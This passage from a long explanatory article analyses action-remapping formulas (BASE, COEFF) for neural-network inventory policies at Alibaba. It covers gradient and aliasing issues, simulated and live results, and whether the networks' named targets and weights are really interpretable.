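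A differentiable simulator treats the formula as part of the policy. To find how the cost changes with the target, it multiplies the rate at which the cost changes with the order by the rate at which the order changes with the target. The second rate is 1 when the shop orders something and 0 when the target is below the current position.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) compares the same two placements for safety filters, which replace an unsafe action with the nearest safe one. BASE contains such a filter, because after subtracting the position from the target, it uses max(…, 0) to pick the nearest order that isn't negative.

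Markgraf and colleagues prove that the best achievable performance is the same in both placements. For methods that choose actions at random and whose critic rates states rather than actions, the individual training updates are also identical. The placements differ for deterministic policies, such as those DDPG trains, because of *action aliasing*, their term for many raw outputs leading to the same action. For example, every target at or below the inventory position gives an order of zero.

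If the filter is part of the environment, a perfect critic predicts the same cost for all these outputs, so its slope is zero. If the filter is part of the policy, the slope of the filter itself is zero in the directions that make no difference. The second problem is always there, whereas a real critic is never perfect, and its errors may leave some slope for the policy to follow. (Nothing guarantees that this slope points the right way.)

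Experiments by Markgraf and colleagues support this analysis. They trained TD3 to balance a pendulum, balance a quadrotor drone, manage a building's energy use, and steer around obstacles. Without any remedy for aliasing, placing the filter in the environment and placing it in the policy worked about equally well on the pendulum. On the other three tasks, the environment placement worked clearly better, and several runs with the filter in the policy failed to converge. When both placements had remedies, the best version of the policy placement did at least as well as the environment placement on every task. However, it took 3 to 12 times as much computing time, mostly because it had to solve and differentiate an optimization problem for each action. BASE avoids this extra computation because its filter only compares two numbers.

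These results suggest that aliasing should hurt BASE more in a differentiable simulator than in DDPG. Xie and colleagues did find that BASE helped less in the simulator, but their explanation is that much of the benefit comes from making the critic's task easier, and the simulator has no critic. Their experiments don't distinguish between the two explanations.

COEFF has a different kind of aliasing, because many combinations of its five weights give the same order. The network still gets a learning signal, since changing the weight on the constant always changes the order, but different combinations may pull the network in different directions. *A Primer on SO(3) Action Representations in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which compares ways for a network to describe rotations in space, concludes that training benefits when each action has a single description that changes smoothly. These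 properties need to hold only in the region that the policy can reach. By that standard, the flat part of BASE matters only if training spends much time there.

### When the order is zero

Suppose the position is 90 and the target is 70. The order is zero and stays zero if the target rises to 71, so the slope is zero too. This slope is accurate for small changes but doesn't show the effect of a large one. If a promotion next week calls for a target of 150, this decision gives the network no signal to raise the target.

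Demand usually restores the training signal, because as the shop sells its surplus, the position falls below any positive target and the next order is positive. But if a plain network turns negative outputs into zero and its output is negative in every state, it never orders anything, and its gradient is zero, so gradient-based training can't correct it.

Recovery can be slow for products that rarely sell. If a product sells one unit a week and its position is 20 units above the target, the next order is 20 weeks away. Alibaba trains on 90-day records, so that product might give no signal in the entire record. The simulated shops of Xie and colleagues, however, start empty, so a surplus can arise only after the policy has ordered too much or its target has fallen.

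Their differentiable-simulator runs have a second flat region because the target cannot go below zero. If the network's output before that cutoff is negative in every state, the target stays at zero and training cannot raise it. A starting output between 20 and 70 keeps the network well away from this region, but in settings where each day's demand depends on the day before, the search range begins at 0, the edge of the region.

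Alvo and colleagues take a similar precaution. Their plain network for a single store ends in softplus, ln(1 + eᶻ), a smooth version of max(z, 0) that flattens out when z is negative. They add 1 to z so that training doesn't begin on the flat part. But a good starting point isn't always enough. *Zero Collapse* (2026) studies networks that learn to bid in auctions, where bids that are too low earn nothing and so give the network nothing to learn from. Starting from higher bids avoided this at first, but some runs later drifted into the flat region.

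Another remedy is to give the formula a small slope everywhere. Let z be the target minus the position. Instead of max(z, 0), the shop could order 5·ln(1 + e^(z/5)):

| Target minus position | Order under BASE | Order under the smooth formula | Slope of the smooth formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 30 | 30.01 | 0.998 |
| 0 | 0 | 3.47 | 0.5 |
| −20 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.018 |
| −50 | 0 | 0.0002 | 0.00005 |

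The network now gets a weak signal at a surplus of 20 units, but still almost none at 50. The formula is also somewhat less clear than BASE, because a shop exactly at its target orders 3.47 units. Because the order is never exactly zero, the formula is no longer onto unless the shop rounds its orders.

*Leveraging Analytic Gradients in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Walter, Markgraf et al., 2025) tested several remedies in differentiable simulators, with ten runs per task. With a nearest-safe-action filter, 2 of 10 pendulum runs got stuck, compared with 1 of 10 without a filter. Like an order, the pendulum's action is a single number, so when its slope vanishes, there is no other direction to learn from. A difference of one run proves little, but the same filter also gave clearly worse results on a drone-balancing task.

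A smooth map with a small slope everywhere didn't solve the problem by itself. One pendulum run still got stuck, and the policies for the two balancing tasks were significantly worse than with the nearest-action filter. Walter and colleagues suspect that the slope for unsafe actions was too small. When they combined the smooth map with a penalty on the distance between the raw action and the safe one, no run got stuck on any task, and the combination gave the best drone results of any filter.

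Walter and colleagues also tried a filter that pulls every action toward the center of the safe set, but trained as if the filter's slope were 1. For BASE, this would keep the orders exact, but the false slope can push training in the wrong direction. They note that it points the right way if the best action is one the filter allows. A shop with too much stock would ideally send some back, which BASE's formula doesn't allow. Training would keep lowering a target that already produces no order and, because all states share the same weights, could also lower targets in states where the shop does need stock.

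The distance penalty has a different side effect in BASE. At a position of 90 and a target of 70, it would penalize the gap of 20 and push the target up toward 90. The order would still be zero, but the target would partly reflect how much stock the shop has, not only how much it needs.

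## What did remapping achieve in inventory control?

In simulated shops, BASE usually produced policies with lower costs than the plain design, and it helped most where the plain design performed badly. On Alibaba's sales records, BASE and COEFF together turned the worst combination of method and formula into the best. Alibaba has since begun using a remapped network to manage all its Tmall stock, and it reports lower inventories with no noticeable rise in stockouts. These live results are evidence for the whole system, and the formulas are only one part of it.

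### Nine comparisons in a simulated shop

Xie and colleagues ran their public experiments on the simulated shop that orders every two days. They used DDPG and PPO, which have critics, and the differentiable simulator, and trained the plain design and BASE with each method. They left out COEFF because the network received only one piece of information about demand. So the experiments that outsiders can rerun don't include BOTH, which did best in Alibaba's own tests.

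Training depends on *hyperparameters*, such as the step size, that must be chosen before it starts. A search program tried 50 combinations, reran the best five with five random seeds each, and selected the best one. It compared them on *validation* histories, demand records that the network doesn't train on. Xie and colleagues then measured the cost with that combination on 100 new *test* histories. They repeated the whole procedure three times and averaged the results.

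The table gives costs as percentages above a benchmark, the cost of the best policy for someone who knows how demand really behaves. Half of the histories in each setting were used for training and half for validation.

| Demand | Method | Validation, plain | Validation, BASE | Test, plain | Test, BASE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent from day to day, 20 histories | DDPG | 7.73 | 6.86 | 8.92 | 7.92 |
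| | PPO | 4.33 | 2.85 | 5.01 | 3.41 |
| | Simulator | 42.69 | 20.57 | 44.64 | 26.40 |
| Correlated from day to day, 20 histories | DDPG | 1.32 | −0.83 | 12.69 | 7.53 |
| | PPO | 6.96 | 1.01 | 19.35 | 10.66 |
| | Simulator | −1.21 | −1.26 | 7.08 | 6.58 |
| Correlated from day to day, 10 histories | DDPG | −2.18 | 1.74 | 15.05 | 8.27 |
| | PPO | 2.97 | 8.36 | 16.75 | 10.86 |
| | Simulator | −5.23 | −3.05 | 9.54 | 9.73 |

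BASE lowered the test cost in eight of the nine cases. In the five cases where the plain design's cost was more than 10% above the benchmark, BASE cut the gap by at least 5 percentage points. For example, the gap for PPO with 20 correlated histories fell from 19.35% to 10.66%, so the cost itself fell by about 7%. In the other four cases, BASE changed the gap by less than 2 points either way. Some of this pattern would appear by chance, since a plain result that was bad by luck is easy to improve on, but the pattern also fits the idea that BASE mainly prevents large mistakes.

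Averages of three runs are too rough to support much weight on the small differences. Plain PPO did worse with 20 correlated histories than with 10, which more data alone shouldn't cause. (Its network was also larger in the 20-history setting, so the extra data may not be to blame.)

Another problem with the PPO results for correlated demand is that the search used different ranges of λ with and without BASE. This setting controls how much PPO relies on its critic rather than on the costs it has observed. The range was 0 to 0.5 with BASE, which means heavy reliance on the critic, and 0.5 to 1 without it. Xie and colleagues don't say why. Perhaps each range suited its design, since BASE seems to make the critic's task easier. Either way, the improvement from 19.35% to 10.66% reflects the change in search range as well as the change in formula.

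The simulated shop is also a favorable setting for BASE. Its customers wait when goods run out, whereas Alibaba's leave, and when demand is independent, the optimal policy is itself a base-stock policy whose target changes over time. The synthetic results therefore measure how much it helps to start training near the right kind of policy. They don't show how BASE performs where a base-stock rule is only roughly right.

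### Worse on validation, better on test

With 10 histories, BASE raised validation costs for all three methods but lowered test costs for DDPG and PPO. Choosing between the two designs by validation cost would have favored the plain one every time, which would have been the wrong choice for DDPG and PPO.

Overfitting is the likely explanation. The search chose among 50 combinations of hyperparameters using only five validation histories. Some combinations do well on so few histories by luck, and the search favors them. Plain DDPG came out 2.18% below the benchmark on validation and 15.05% above it on test, a difference of 17.2 points. With BASE, the difference was 6.5 points. BASE also came with a smaller difference for PPO, 2.5 points instead of 13.8, but for the simulator the difference fell only from 14.8 to 12.8.

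If this explanation is right, BASE partly works as regularization in the ordinary sense, since training tends to produce policies that respond less to the quirks of a few histories. The name "policy regularization" would then be more apt than the formulas alone suggest. The evidence is thin, though, and one case counts against it. With independent demand, the simulator's difference between validation and test grew from 2.0 to 5.8 points under BASE.

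Xie and colleagues also use overfitting to explain why the simulator sometimes does worse than DDPG. A critic can reuse what it learns from one day on other days of the same history, which the simulator can't do. A separate experiment, which trained only the simulator with BASE, supports this explanation. Longer training histories didn't reliably make up for having few of them. With five histories of 129 days each, the test cost was still about 8% above the benchmark, compared with 1.8% for 20 histories of the same length.

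### How many trials does it take?

A good formula should also make hyperparameters easier to choose. With independent demand, plain DDPG needed 17 combinations before the best one beat the simulator, and plain PPO needed 32. BASE reduced these numbers to 11 and 7. A single trial takes about 24 hours on Alibaba's data, so a similar reduction would matter there.

However, these counts come from the setting where the simulator did worst. Even with BASE, its test cost was 26% above the benchmark, so it was easy for the critic-based methods to beat. With 20 correlated histories, the simulator still had the lowest test cost after all the tuning, at 6.58% above the benchmark against 7.53% for DDPG with BASE. With 10 correlated histories, BASE changed which method won. Plain DDPG lost to the simulator by more than 5 points, but DDPG with BASE beat the simulator both with and without BASE.

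### Alibaba's sales records

The cost formula from the synthetic experiments is hard to use in a real company, because nobody can observe how many customers left without buying or say exactly what each was worth. Alibaba tracks two other measures. The *stockout rate* is the percentage of days on which demand used up all the stock. *Turnover time* is the average stock left at the end of a day divided by average daily sales, so a shop that has 200 units left and sells 20 a day has a turnover time of 10 days.

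A policy can improve either stockouts or turnover at the expense of the other by ordering more or less of everything. Alibaba therefore trained its networks on a weighted combination of the two, in which one percentage point of stockouts was worth about two days of turnover.

Alibaba trained the networks on 50,000 histories of 90 days each, from July to September 2024, and used 5,000 more for validation. The test used 5,000 histories from a different season, February to April 2025, and, according to slides by Xie and colleagues, different combinations of product and warehouse. Alibaba ran ten trials of each version, one after another. It had stopped testing PPO at this scale because DDPG generally did better.

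The company publishes only differences from DDPG with BOTH, so positive numbers in the table mean worse results than that version's, and negative numbers mean better ones. The last column combines the two measures at Alibaba's own rate, which for plain DDPG gives 2 × 10.10 + 6.13 = 26.33 days.

| Method | Formula | Stockout rate (points) | Turnover time (days) | Combined (days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
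| DDPG | none | +10.10 | +6.13 | +26.33 |
| DDPG | BASE | +6.03 | +6.46 | +18.52 |
| DDPG | COEFF | +4.41 | −0.41 | +8.41 |
| DDPG | BOTH | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Simulator | none | +2.10 | −1.25 | +2.95 |
| Simulator | BASE | +2.18 | −2.81 | +1.55 |
| Simulator | COEFF | +1.74 | +3.80 | +7.28 |
| Simulator | BOTH | +1.91 | +0.23 | +4.05 |

Remapping greatly improved DDPG's combined score. COEFF improved it by 17.92 days and BASE by 7.81. COEFF's larger gain is plausible, since it is the formula that restores each product's scale. The two gains are nearly additive, with a sum of 25.73 days compared with 26.33 for BOTH.

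The results for the simulator are much weaker. BASE improved its score by 1.40 days, but COEFF worsened it by 4.33 days and BOTH by 1.10 days. Xie and colleagues correctly say that BASE produces the best version of the simulator. They also say more broadly that the formulas improve both kinds of method, but on these data only BASE improved the simulator.

COEFF and BOTH would still do worse than the plain simulator at any reasonable exchange rate between stockouts and turnover. For COEFF to do better, a point of stockouts would have to be worth more than 14 days of turnover, and for BOTH it would have to be worth almost 8. The paper doesn't explain why they made the results worse. It describes the figures as one edition of a routine internal test, and outsiders can't tell how much the results vary between editions.

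The plain simulator also beat every version of DDPG except BOTH, so most of the 26-day improvement came from fixing a method that did very badly on this task. A company that already used the plain simulator would gain 2.95 days by switching to DDPG with BOTH, or 1.40 days by keeping the simulator and adding BASE. Xie and colleagues call the 1.55-day lead of DDPG with BOTH over the simulator with BASE comfortable, but the simulator with BASE would come first if a point of stockouts were worth less than about 1.3 days.

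Xie and colleagues acknowledge that running more tuning trials in parallel could have narrowed plain DDPG's gap to BOTH. They add that ten trials is realistic for Alibaba, which is fair, since a company that retrains every month and a half has limited use for a method that needs months of tuning.

It isn't clear why DDPG with BOTH beat the simulator here. In the synthetic experiments, the simulator's weakness faded as the number of histories grew, and Alibaba had tens of thousands. Xie and colleagues suggested in their November 2025 draft that even this many might be too few for such detailed data. In the final version, they say only that the reasons may differ from those in the synthetic experiments.

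### The pilot, the rollout and the following summer

Alibaba started the project in June 2023 and first used the new policy on live orders in July 2024. The pilot covered 10% of its international products. The company compared the changes in these products with those in the other 90% over the same period, a method called *difference-in-differences*. If turnover time falls by 12 days for the piloted products and by 2 days for the rest, the policy's estimated effect is a 10-day reduction. By this method, the policy reduced turnover time by 9.53 days and the stockout rate by 0.83%.

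The comparison removes the effect of anything that influenced all international products equally, such as a slow season. But Xie and colleagues say that the piloted products were "cherry-picked to be problematic", with plenty of room for improvement. Products with unusually large surpluses tend to move back toward normal whoever orders them, because the surplus eventually sells. This probably accounts for some of the 9.53 days, but how much can't be worked out from the published figures. "A/B test", the term used in the slides, is the wrong label for the pilot because it normally means that products were assigned to the new treatment at random, and these were hand-picked.

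In April 2025, Alibaba extended the policy to all international products and 87% of domestic ones. Too few products remained under the old system to repeat the earlier comparison, so the company simulated what the old system would have done that month, using the delivery delays and ordering intervals that actually occurred. Average turnover time was one day shorter than in the simulation for international products and two days shorter for domestic ones, with no distinguishable difference in stockouts.

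This comparison covers nearly all products, so hand-picking is no longer a problem. The gains appear in every sales category that Xie and colleagues report. For domestic products, they range from 4.04 days for the fastest sellers to 0.64 days for the slowest. For international products, they vary less, from 0.82 to 1.36 days.

The weakness of this comparison is that the new policy's results are real and the old system's are simulated. The simulator must estimate what demand would have been on days when the real shop sold out, and it may leave out common problems such as a supplier sending less than the shop ordered. Any such error affects only the old system's score. Alibaba could check for this by simulating the new policy over the same month and comparing the output with the real results, but Xie and colleagues report no such check.

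The old system was also weaker for domestic products. There were so many of them that it used a simpler and faster search for the best order, and Xie and colleagues name this as one reason for the larger domestic gain. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* describes the result as an improvement on "an already-tuned incumbent", which makes the old system sound stronger for domestic products than Xie and colleagues say it was.

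Alibaba estimated the financial value of the April result by assuming an average inventory worth 5 billion RMB. It estimates a reduction of 350 million RMB, or 7%, which saves about 13.3 million RMB a year in the cost of capital. Columbia Business School, where one of the paper's academic leads teaches, gives these figures as roughly $50 million and $1.8 million. The annual saving is modest for a retailer of this size. It excludes any savings on warehouse space and doesn't subtract what Alibaba spent on computing and staff.

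The last and simplest comparison is between years. Average turnover time for international products was 20% lower in July and August 2025 than in the same months of 2024. The company told Xie and colleagues that stockouts hadn't become noticeably worse. The researchers chose these months because Tmall has no major promotions then, and because the period included retraining, which could have disrupted a fragile system but evidently didn't. However, a lot can change in a year, and they don't claim to have controlled for it.

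The 20% is also hard to square with the April result. A one-day cut is a 20% cut only if the average was five days to begin with, and the pilot alone cut turnover by nearly ten days on its products. Either the policy improved a lot after April, or much of the 20% had other causes. (The pilot was already running on some products in July 2024, but this should make the later drop look smaller, if anything.)

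By October 2025, the policy managed all of Alibaba's own stock on Tmall, which included more than 100,000 products in about 20 warehouses, or over a million product-warehouse pairs. A company would be unlikely to extend a system to all its products if they often ran out of stock as a result, though adoption doesn't measure performance directly. INFORMS, the professional society for operations research, named the work a finalist for its 2025 Daniel H. Wagner Prize, which another team won.

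### What else changed at Alibaba

All three live comparisons tested the new system against an older one, rather than against the same network without the formulas, so they cannot show what remapping contributed.

Alibaba's earlier systems also differed in many other ways, according to an appendix to the paper. The company had used reinforcement learning for some products since 2020, but had to group similar products and train a separate model for each group. Bestsellers and slow sellers had different goals and suppliers, and the slow sellers had too little data. Each group needed its own inputs, networks and tuning, and a dedicated team of scientists to maintain them. For many other products, the company forecast demand, then calculated an order from the forecast. A few engineers and one or two scientists could maintain that system.

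The new system replaced all of this with a single model. Xie and colleagues say that the formulas made this possible, and they list four engineering changes that supported it:

- The company's goals for service and turnover now feed automatically into the costs that the network trains on.
- The network receives more information about products, suppliers and sales channels.
- The networks are larger.
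- Automated experiments have replaced manual tuning. They use the Taguchi method, which tests a small, carefully chosen set of combinations instead of all of them.

Any of these could have improved the results without a new formula. One of the main advantages claimed for remapping is that it reduces the work of finding good hyperparameters, and the automated tuning does that too.

The offline tests support the formulas more strongly, because plain DDPG did far worse than DDPG with BOTH on the same data and with the same number of trials. If Alibaba was going to use DDPG for all its products, it very probably needed the formulas. But the simulator results suggest that it could have achieved fairly similar results without them by using a different training method.

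The experiments show that a sensible starting point is valuable when data and training time are limited. They don't test Columbia Business School's broader conclusion that "more freedom is not always better" for such systems, because remapping removes hardly any freedom.

### Evidence from other teams

The code for the synthetic experiments is public, but no independent rerun seems to have appeared by December 2026. The Tmall tests depend on private data. The closest thing to outside support comes from a mostly Munich-based team that applied the idea to a harder problem.

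In *Hard Constraints, Smooth Gradients*, Helm, Doerr and colleagues (2026) plan production in factories where several products need the same parts and machines. They follow the Alibaba work in having the network output a target level for each item. The target is for the item's *echelon* stock, which also counts units already built into later products. Subtracting the current position from the target gives a desired production quantity, and a further step finds a nearby plan that the available parts and machines allow. They train the network with a differentiable simulator. In two of the three synthetic settings, BASE made less difference to this training method than to any other.

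On 24 three-item problems small enough to solve optimally, the neural network's cost averaged 1.0% above the optimum, compared with 2.0% for the best policy with fixed target levels. On larger problems, its savings over fixed targets reached 9.9% with 10 items and 15.3% with 40, and were largest when capacity was tight and demand variable. On a 14-item benchmark from ASML, which makes chip-making machines, the network cost 0.9 to 1.8% less than the best rule known for that problem, a base-stock policy with targets based on forecasts.

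These results show that a network can set targets better than classical methods do, but not that outputting targets is better than outputting quantities, because the rival policies use targets too. To justify having the network output target levels, Helm and colleagues cite the results of an ablation study, in which they replace parts of their design and measure the effect.

The same study shows how much a poorly chosen formula can raise costs. Suppose two products share a machine that can make two units in total, and the allowed plan nearest to the network's output is 1.2 units of one and 0.8 of the other. Rounding down gives one unit and none, which leaves half the machine's capacity unused. To make one unit of each, the network would have to produce a plan of exactly 1 and 1. The formula is still onto, since some raw output gives that plan, but a trained network will practically never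 produce it. Helm and colleagues designed a rounding step that makes every allowed whole-unit plan reachable from a whole region of raw outputs. When they replaced it with simple rounding down, costs rose by up to 35.9%.

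## Does the named output mean what its name says?

If a BASE network always orders 30, a planner sees a target of 70 when the inventory position is 40 and a target of 120 when it is 90, but the policy holds the stock near neither level. Because the network can undo the formula that turns targets into orders, its output can be labelled a target without being a level that the policy maintains.

Whenever the order is positive, the target equals the order plus the position. The same sum works for a plain network, where an order of 30 at a position of 90 gives a "target" of 120. So a single target contains no more information than the order and the position together. It becomes useful only if it stays the same when the position changes, because then one number is enough to predict the orders at many positions.

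### How far the target moves with the stock

Let c be the change in the target for each extra unit of stock. Suppose the position is 90, the target is 120, and the planner learns that 10 of the units on order will never arrive.

| c | New target | New order | What the target is worth to the planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 120 | 40 | The subtraction gives the right answer |
| 0.5 | 115 | 35 | The subtraction overstates the change by half the missing units |
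| 1 | 110 | 30 | The order ignores the stock, as in "always order 30" |

Xie and colleagues expect the target to depend mostly on information about demand, which would put c near 0, but they offer this as an intuition and don't measure it. Their intuition has some support, since BASE often starts training with a nearly constant target, and in two of their synthetic settings the optimal target doesn't depend on the stock.

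At Alibaba, the ideal value is not exactly 0 either, because with lost sales a good policy sets different targets for Shops A and B. The better the network handles lost sales, the less its target resembles the fixed level in a textbook. A planner could still use the target after learning how much it usually changes and for which deliveries.

The label is least reliable when the order is zero, because any target below the position gives that same order. A planner who sees a target of 20 at a position of 90 might conclude that the network predicts a collapse in demand, but the number may just be a by-product of what the network learned in other states.

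### Many sets of weights, one order

COEFF has this problem in nearly every state, because several weights combine into one order. Suppose recent demand is 40, the forecast is 30, and the constant is 1. All of these weights give an order of 30:

| Weight on recent demand | Weight on forecast | Weight on constant | Order | Order a planner would expect if recent demand rose to 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
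| 0.5 | 0.2 | 4 | 30 | 35 |
| 1.5 | −1 | 0 | 30 | 45 |
| 0 | 0 | 30 | 30 | 30 |

A planner would conclude from the first row that recent demand matters most and the forecast matters a little. The second row suggests that a higher forecast reduces the order, and the third that demand doesn't matter. The order is 30 in each case, so the cost is the same, and training on this state alone can't favor one over another.

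The weights may depend on the training method rather than on demand. Suppose the three weights are trained directly on this one state, starting from zero. Plain gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to its feature and ends near 0.48, 0.36 and 0.01. Adam, which Xie and colleagues use, moves all three equally and ends near 0.42 for each. A penalty on the total size of the weights would favor 0.75, 0 and 0, because the largest feature needs the smallest weight. In a real network, all states share the same parameters, which narrows the possible weights but doesn't eliminate these effects.

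A second difficulty is that the weights themselves depend on the inputs. If a feature f_j rises slightly, the order changes at the rate

w_j + Σₖ fₖ · ∂wₖ/∂f_j.

The planner sees the first term, which is the weight, but not the sum, which is the effect of the change on all the weights. In the slide example, a planner who sees a weight of 1.1 might conclude that 100 extra units of recent demand add 110 units to the order, but that feature's contribution doesn't change.

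COEFF on its own can't avoid this, because the stock affects the order only through the weights. Suppose the shop should order 80 units when it has 40 in stock and 30 units when it has 90, and the whole order is a forecast of 50 multiplied by its weight. The weight then has to fall from 1.6 to 0.6. A planner could take this to mean that the network treats the forecast as less reliable, when the only change is that the shop has more stock. BOTH subtracts the stock separately, so its weights can stay the same.

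### Other networks that produce their own coefficients

In *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018) encountered the same difficulty years before COEFF. They started from a linear model, in which each coefficient gives the effect of one feature, and let a network compute the coefficients θ(x) separately for each input. The prediction has the same form as COEFF, θ(x)ᵀh(x), where h(x) is a list of understandable features. They warn that without further constraints such a model is "surely no more interpretable than" any other deep network.

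Their remedy is a penalty during training. When the features are the inputs themselves, it is the distance

‖∇f(x) − θ(x)‖,

where ∇f(x) lists how fast the prediction really changes with each input. The penalty is zero when every coefficient equals the effect it appears to describe. On a task of recognizing handwritten digits, accuracy was 99.11% without the penalty and 98.7% with the strongest one. *Self-Explaining Reinforcement Learning for Mobile Network Resource Allocation* (2025) uses the same kind of model, with a stability term, for a learned policy.

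Applying this penalty to every input of COEFF would do harm. The demand features don't contain the stock, so the penalty would push the order to stop responding to stock. With BOTH, applying the penalty to the target would reduce how much the target moves with the stock, and a planner wants a target that doesn't move with it.

Kadra, Pineda Arango and Grabocka (2024), in *Interpretable Mesomorphic Networks for Tabular Data*, used a similar design for tabular data and described the result as "free-lunch explainability". But Hammer, Thambawita and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Predictive Performance and Interpretability for Mesomorphic Neural Networks*, found the coefficients "severely underdetermined" and give a simple example. If the true rule is y = x₁ + 3x₂, then y is 14 when x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 4. A network can produce 14 with coefficients of 7 and 0, although the true effects are 1 and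 3.

They also showed this in a trained network. The data followed y = 1 + x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂ plus a little noise, and the network's squared error was 0.0115, close to the minimum possible of about 0.0100. At the test point they examined, the true effects of the two features were 0.667 and 0.905, but the network's coefficients were −0.005 and 0.009. The intercept, the equivalent of COEFF's constant, supplied nearly the whole prediction, as in the third row of the table above.

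The result comes from one random seed and one test point, and Hammer and colleagues attribute it partly to a penalty on the size of the coefficients, which Xie and colleagues don't mention using. With another type of network, the coefficients were 0.488 and 0.702, which are too small but not meaningless. A broader benchmark, with ten seeds, measures the squared error between each coefficient and the model's actual response to a small change. The error was 0.02 on data with a linear rule but 3.95 on data with sudden steps, compared with 8.81 for coefficients drawn at random.

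Their own penalty uses the coefficients from one point to extrapolate to nearby points, and penalizes the gap between the extrapolation and the network's real prediction there. With it, the error on the stepped data fell to 0.13. On seven real datasets, a standard accuracy score rose on average from 0.808 to 0.818, although it fell on two of them, so at least in these tests, making the coefficients meaningful didn't reduce accuracy much.

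Richman and Wüthrich's *LocalGLMnet* (2021) is more optimistic about unpenalized coefficients. The coefficient on x₁ could equal x₂/x₁, which would turn the term for x₁ into x₂, but they never saw this in their tests. In one test with eight features and 100,000 training examples, the fitted coefficient was near ½ for the feature whose true effect was ½. The coefficients were near zero for both features that had no effect, including one that had a 50% correlation with a feature that did have an effect.

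Two differences make this result less reassuring for COEFF. LocalGLMnet's intercept is a single fixed number, so the network can't move a whole prediction into it. In COEFF, as in Hammer and colleagues' model, the network sets the weight on the constant separately for each state. The features in the LocalGLMnet test were also mostly independent, whereas Alibaba's recent sales, past sales and forecasts all describe demand for the same product and probably rise and fall together.

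*When Are Neural Interaction Discoveries Real?* (2026) argues that the inputs in the data matter more here than the type of network. If the forecast rises whenever recent sales do, the records contain almost no cases that separate their effects, and more training won't supply them. Even fixed coefficients are ambiguous in this way. *The limits of interpretability in multiple linear regression* (2026) fits ordinary linear models to 500 random resamples of the data. The models predict well, but their weights are too unstable to show reliably which features matter. Penalizing large weights helped, but the penalty that gave the best predictions was not necessarily the best for interpretation.

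In *Aligned explanations in neural networks*, Lobet and Chiaromonte (2026) call an explanation *aligned* if the prediction is built directly from it, and *meaningful* if it picks out what is relevant. They trained an image classifier that multiplies each pixel by a coefficient and adds up the results. One version classified images accurately, but its coefficients located the relevant objects hardly better than chance. A version whose final layers preserved the layout of the image located them much better. BASE and COEFF are aligned by construction, since every order comes from the target or the weights, but their formulas don't guarantee that they are meaningful.

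### Labels that carry extra information

*Concept bottleneck models* have a similar problem. These models first score human-named concepts, such as "young", and then use the scores to predict an answer. *Leakage* occurs when a score also carries information that doesn't belong to its concept. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) describes a model that encodes the name of a basketball team in its score for "young", because the team helps it classify the person as male. Leakage is hard to notice because the concept scores can still be accurate and the final predictions don't get worse. According to *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), leakage makes a model harder to interpret and harder to correct by changing a concept's score.

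A BASE network that always orders 30 is an extreme case of leakage. Its target always equals the inventory position plus 30, so anyone who knows the target can work out the inventory position exactly. A target is supposed to describe what the shop needs rather than what it has.

Researchers have several ways to measure leakage in concept models. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports how much more a predicted concept reveals about the answer than the concept's true value does, with zero meaning no leakage. The figure was 0.0523 for the standard design, 0.0982 for one that represents each concept by a list of numbers, and 0.1084 for a probabilistic design. A fourth design scored only 0.0017, but for an unwelcome reason: it predicts the answer from the image and not from its concepts. A low score is therefore no proof that the named concepts do any work. (All four figures come from a single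 random seed.)

In *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025) estimate leakage by training a classifier, and find that the choice of classifier affects how stable the estimate is. They validated their measure mainly on synthetic data, where they could control the amount of leakage.

The main obstacle to checking inventory targets is that nobody has the true values. A person can tell from a photograph whether the subject is young, but a sales record doesn't contain the right target level. The simulated shop in Xie and colleagues' first synthetic setting is an exception, because they calculate the optimal target for each period exactly. They could have compared the network's targets with these optimal ones, but they compare only the costs.

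### Testing the label

Anyone who can run a trained network can check how far its labels deserve their names.

For BASE, the most direct check is to measure c by adding 10 units to the stock in each of a set of real states, leaving all other inputs unchanged, and seeing how far the target moves. This is best done separately for stock on hand and for each pending delivery, since timing matters when sales are lost. States with no order should be left out because their targets are arbitrary. The results should include the spread of c as well as its average, because values of 0.5 and −0.5 would average to zero and wrongly suggest that the target doesn't move.

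The same check works on a plain network, where c is 1 plus the change in the order for each extra unit of stock. Maggiar and colleagues found that purchases fell almost one for one with stock, which puts c near 0. Their network had no target in its formula, yet the evidence that it ordered up to a steady level is better than the published evidence for BASE.

COEFF needs a different check, which is to train several networks from different random starting points and compare their weights in the same states. If the networks agree on the orders but not on the weights, a planner shouldn't rely much on what the weights appear to mean. This comparison adds little for BASE, because networks that place the same positive order in the same state must also have the same target. Agreement is weaker evidence than disagreement, since the optimizer may bias all the networks toward similar weights. The comparison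 is also useful at a company that retrains regularly, as Alibaba does. If the weight on the forecast drops from 0.8 to 0.5 after retraining, planners need to know whether the policy has changed or only its description.

The most informative test is to use the named quantity to predict what the network will do, and then run the network. In the earlier table, the three sets of weights predict orders of 35, 45 and 30 if recent demand rises to 50. At most one of these can be right, and none may be if the weights change with demand. The neighboring-point penalty of Hammer and colleagues can also be used as a test of this kind. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola instead search for the worst case, which is the nearby input for which the coefficients change most relative to the change in the features. The changes tested should be realistic. If recent sales and the forecast always move together, how the network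 would respond to one of them moving alone matters little.

Passing these tests would show that a label describes the policy correctly, but the policy could still be bad. A network could hold a steady target of 500 for a product that needs 120, although the label would let the planner see the mistake.

Xie and colleagues report none of these tests. They compare networks trained from different random seeds only on cost. They say Alibaba's ordering decisions remain "interpretable", but so far that claim rests on the form of the formulas. Outsiders could use the public code to measure c for BASE, but the public experiments don't cover COEFF or BOTH.

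Instead of relying on tests, a designer can limit the drift in advance. *LiD-GLM* (Splittgerber, Koenen and colleagues, 2026) adds a network to a linear model and limits how quickly the network's part can change with the inputs, because the network could otherwise absorb or cancel the model's coefficients. If a designer limited c in BASE to between −0.2 and 0.2, 10 missing units would always raise a positive order by 8 to 12 units. The target would then be trustworthy, but BASE would become a restriction because it would exclude "always order 30".

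### Do people make better decisions with readable numbers?

Even a label that passes every test may not help the people who use it. Xie and colleagues report no study in which planners tried to predict or correct the network's orders, with or without the named quantities. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola also use examples rather than user tests to judge how understandable their explanations are.

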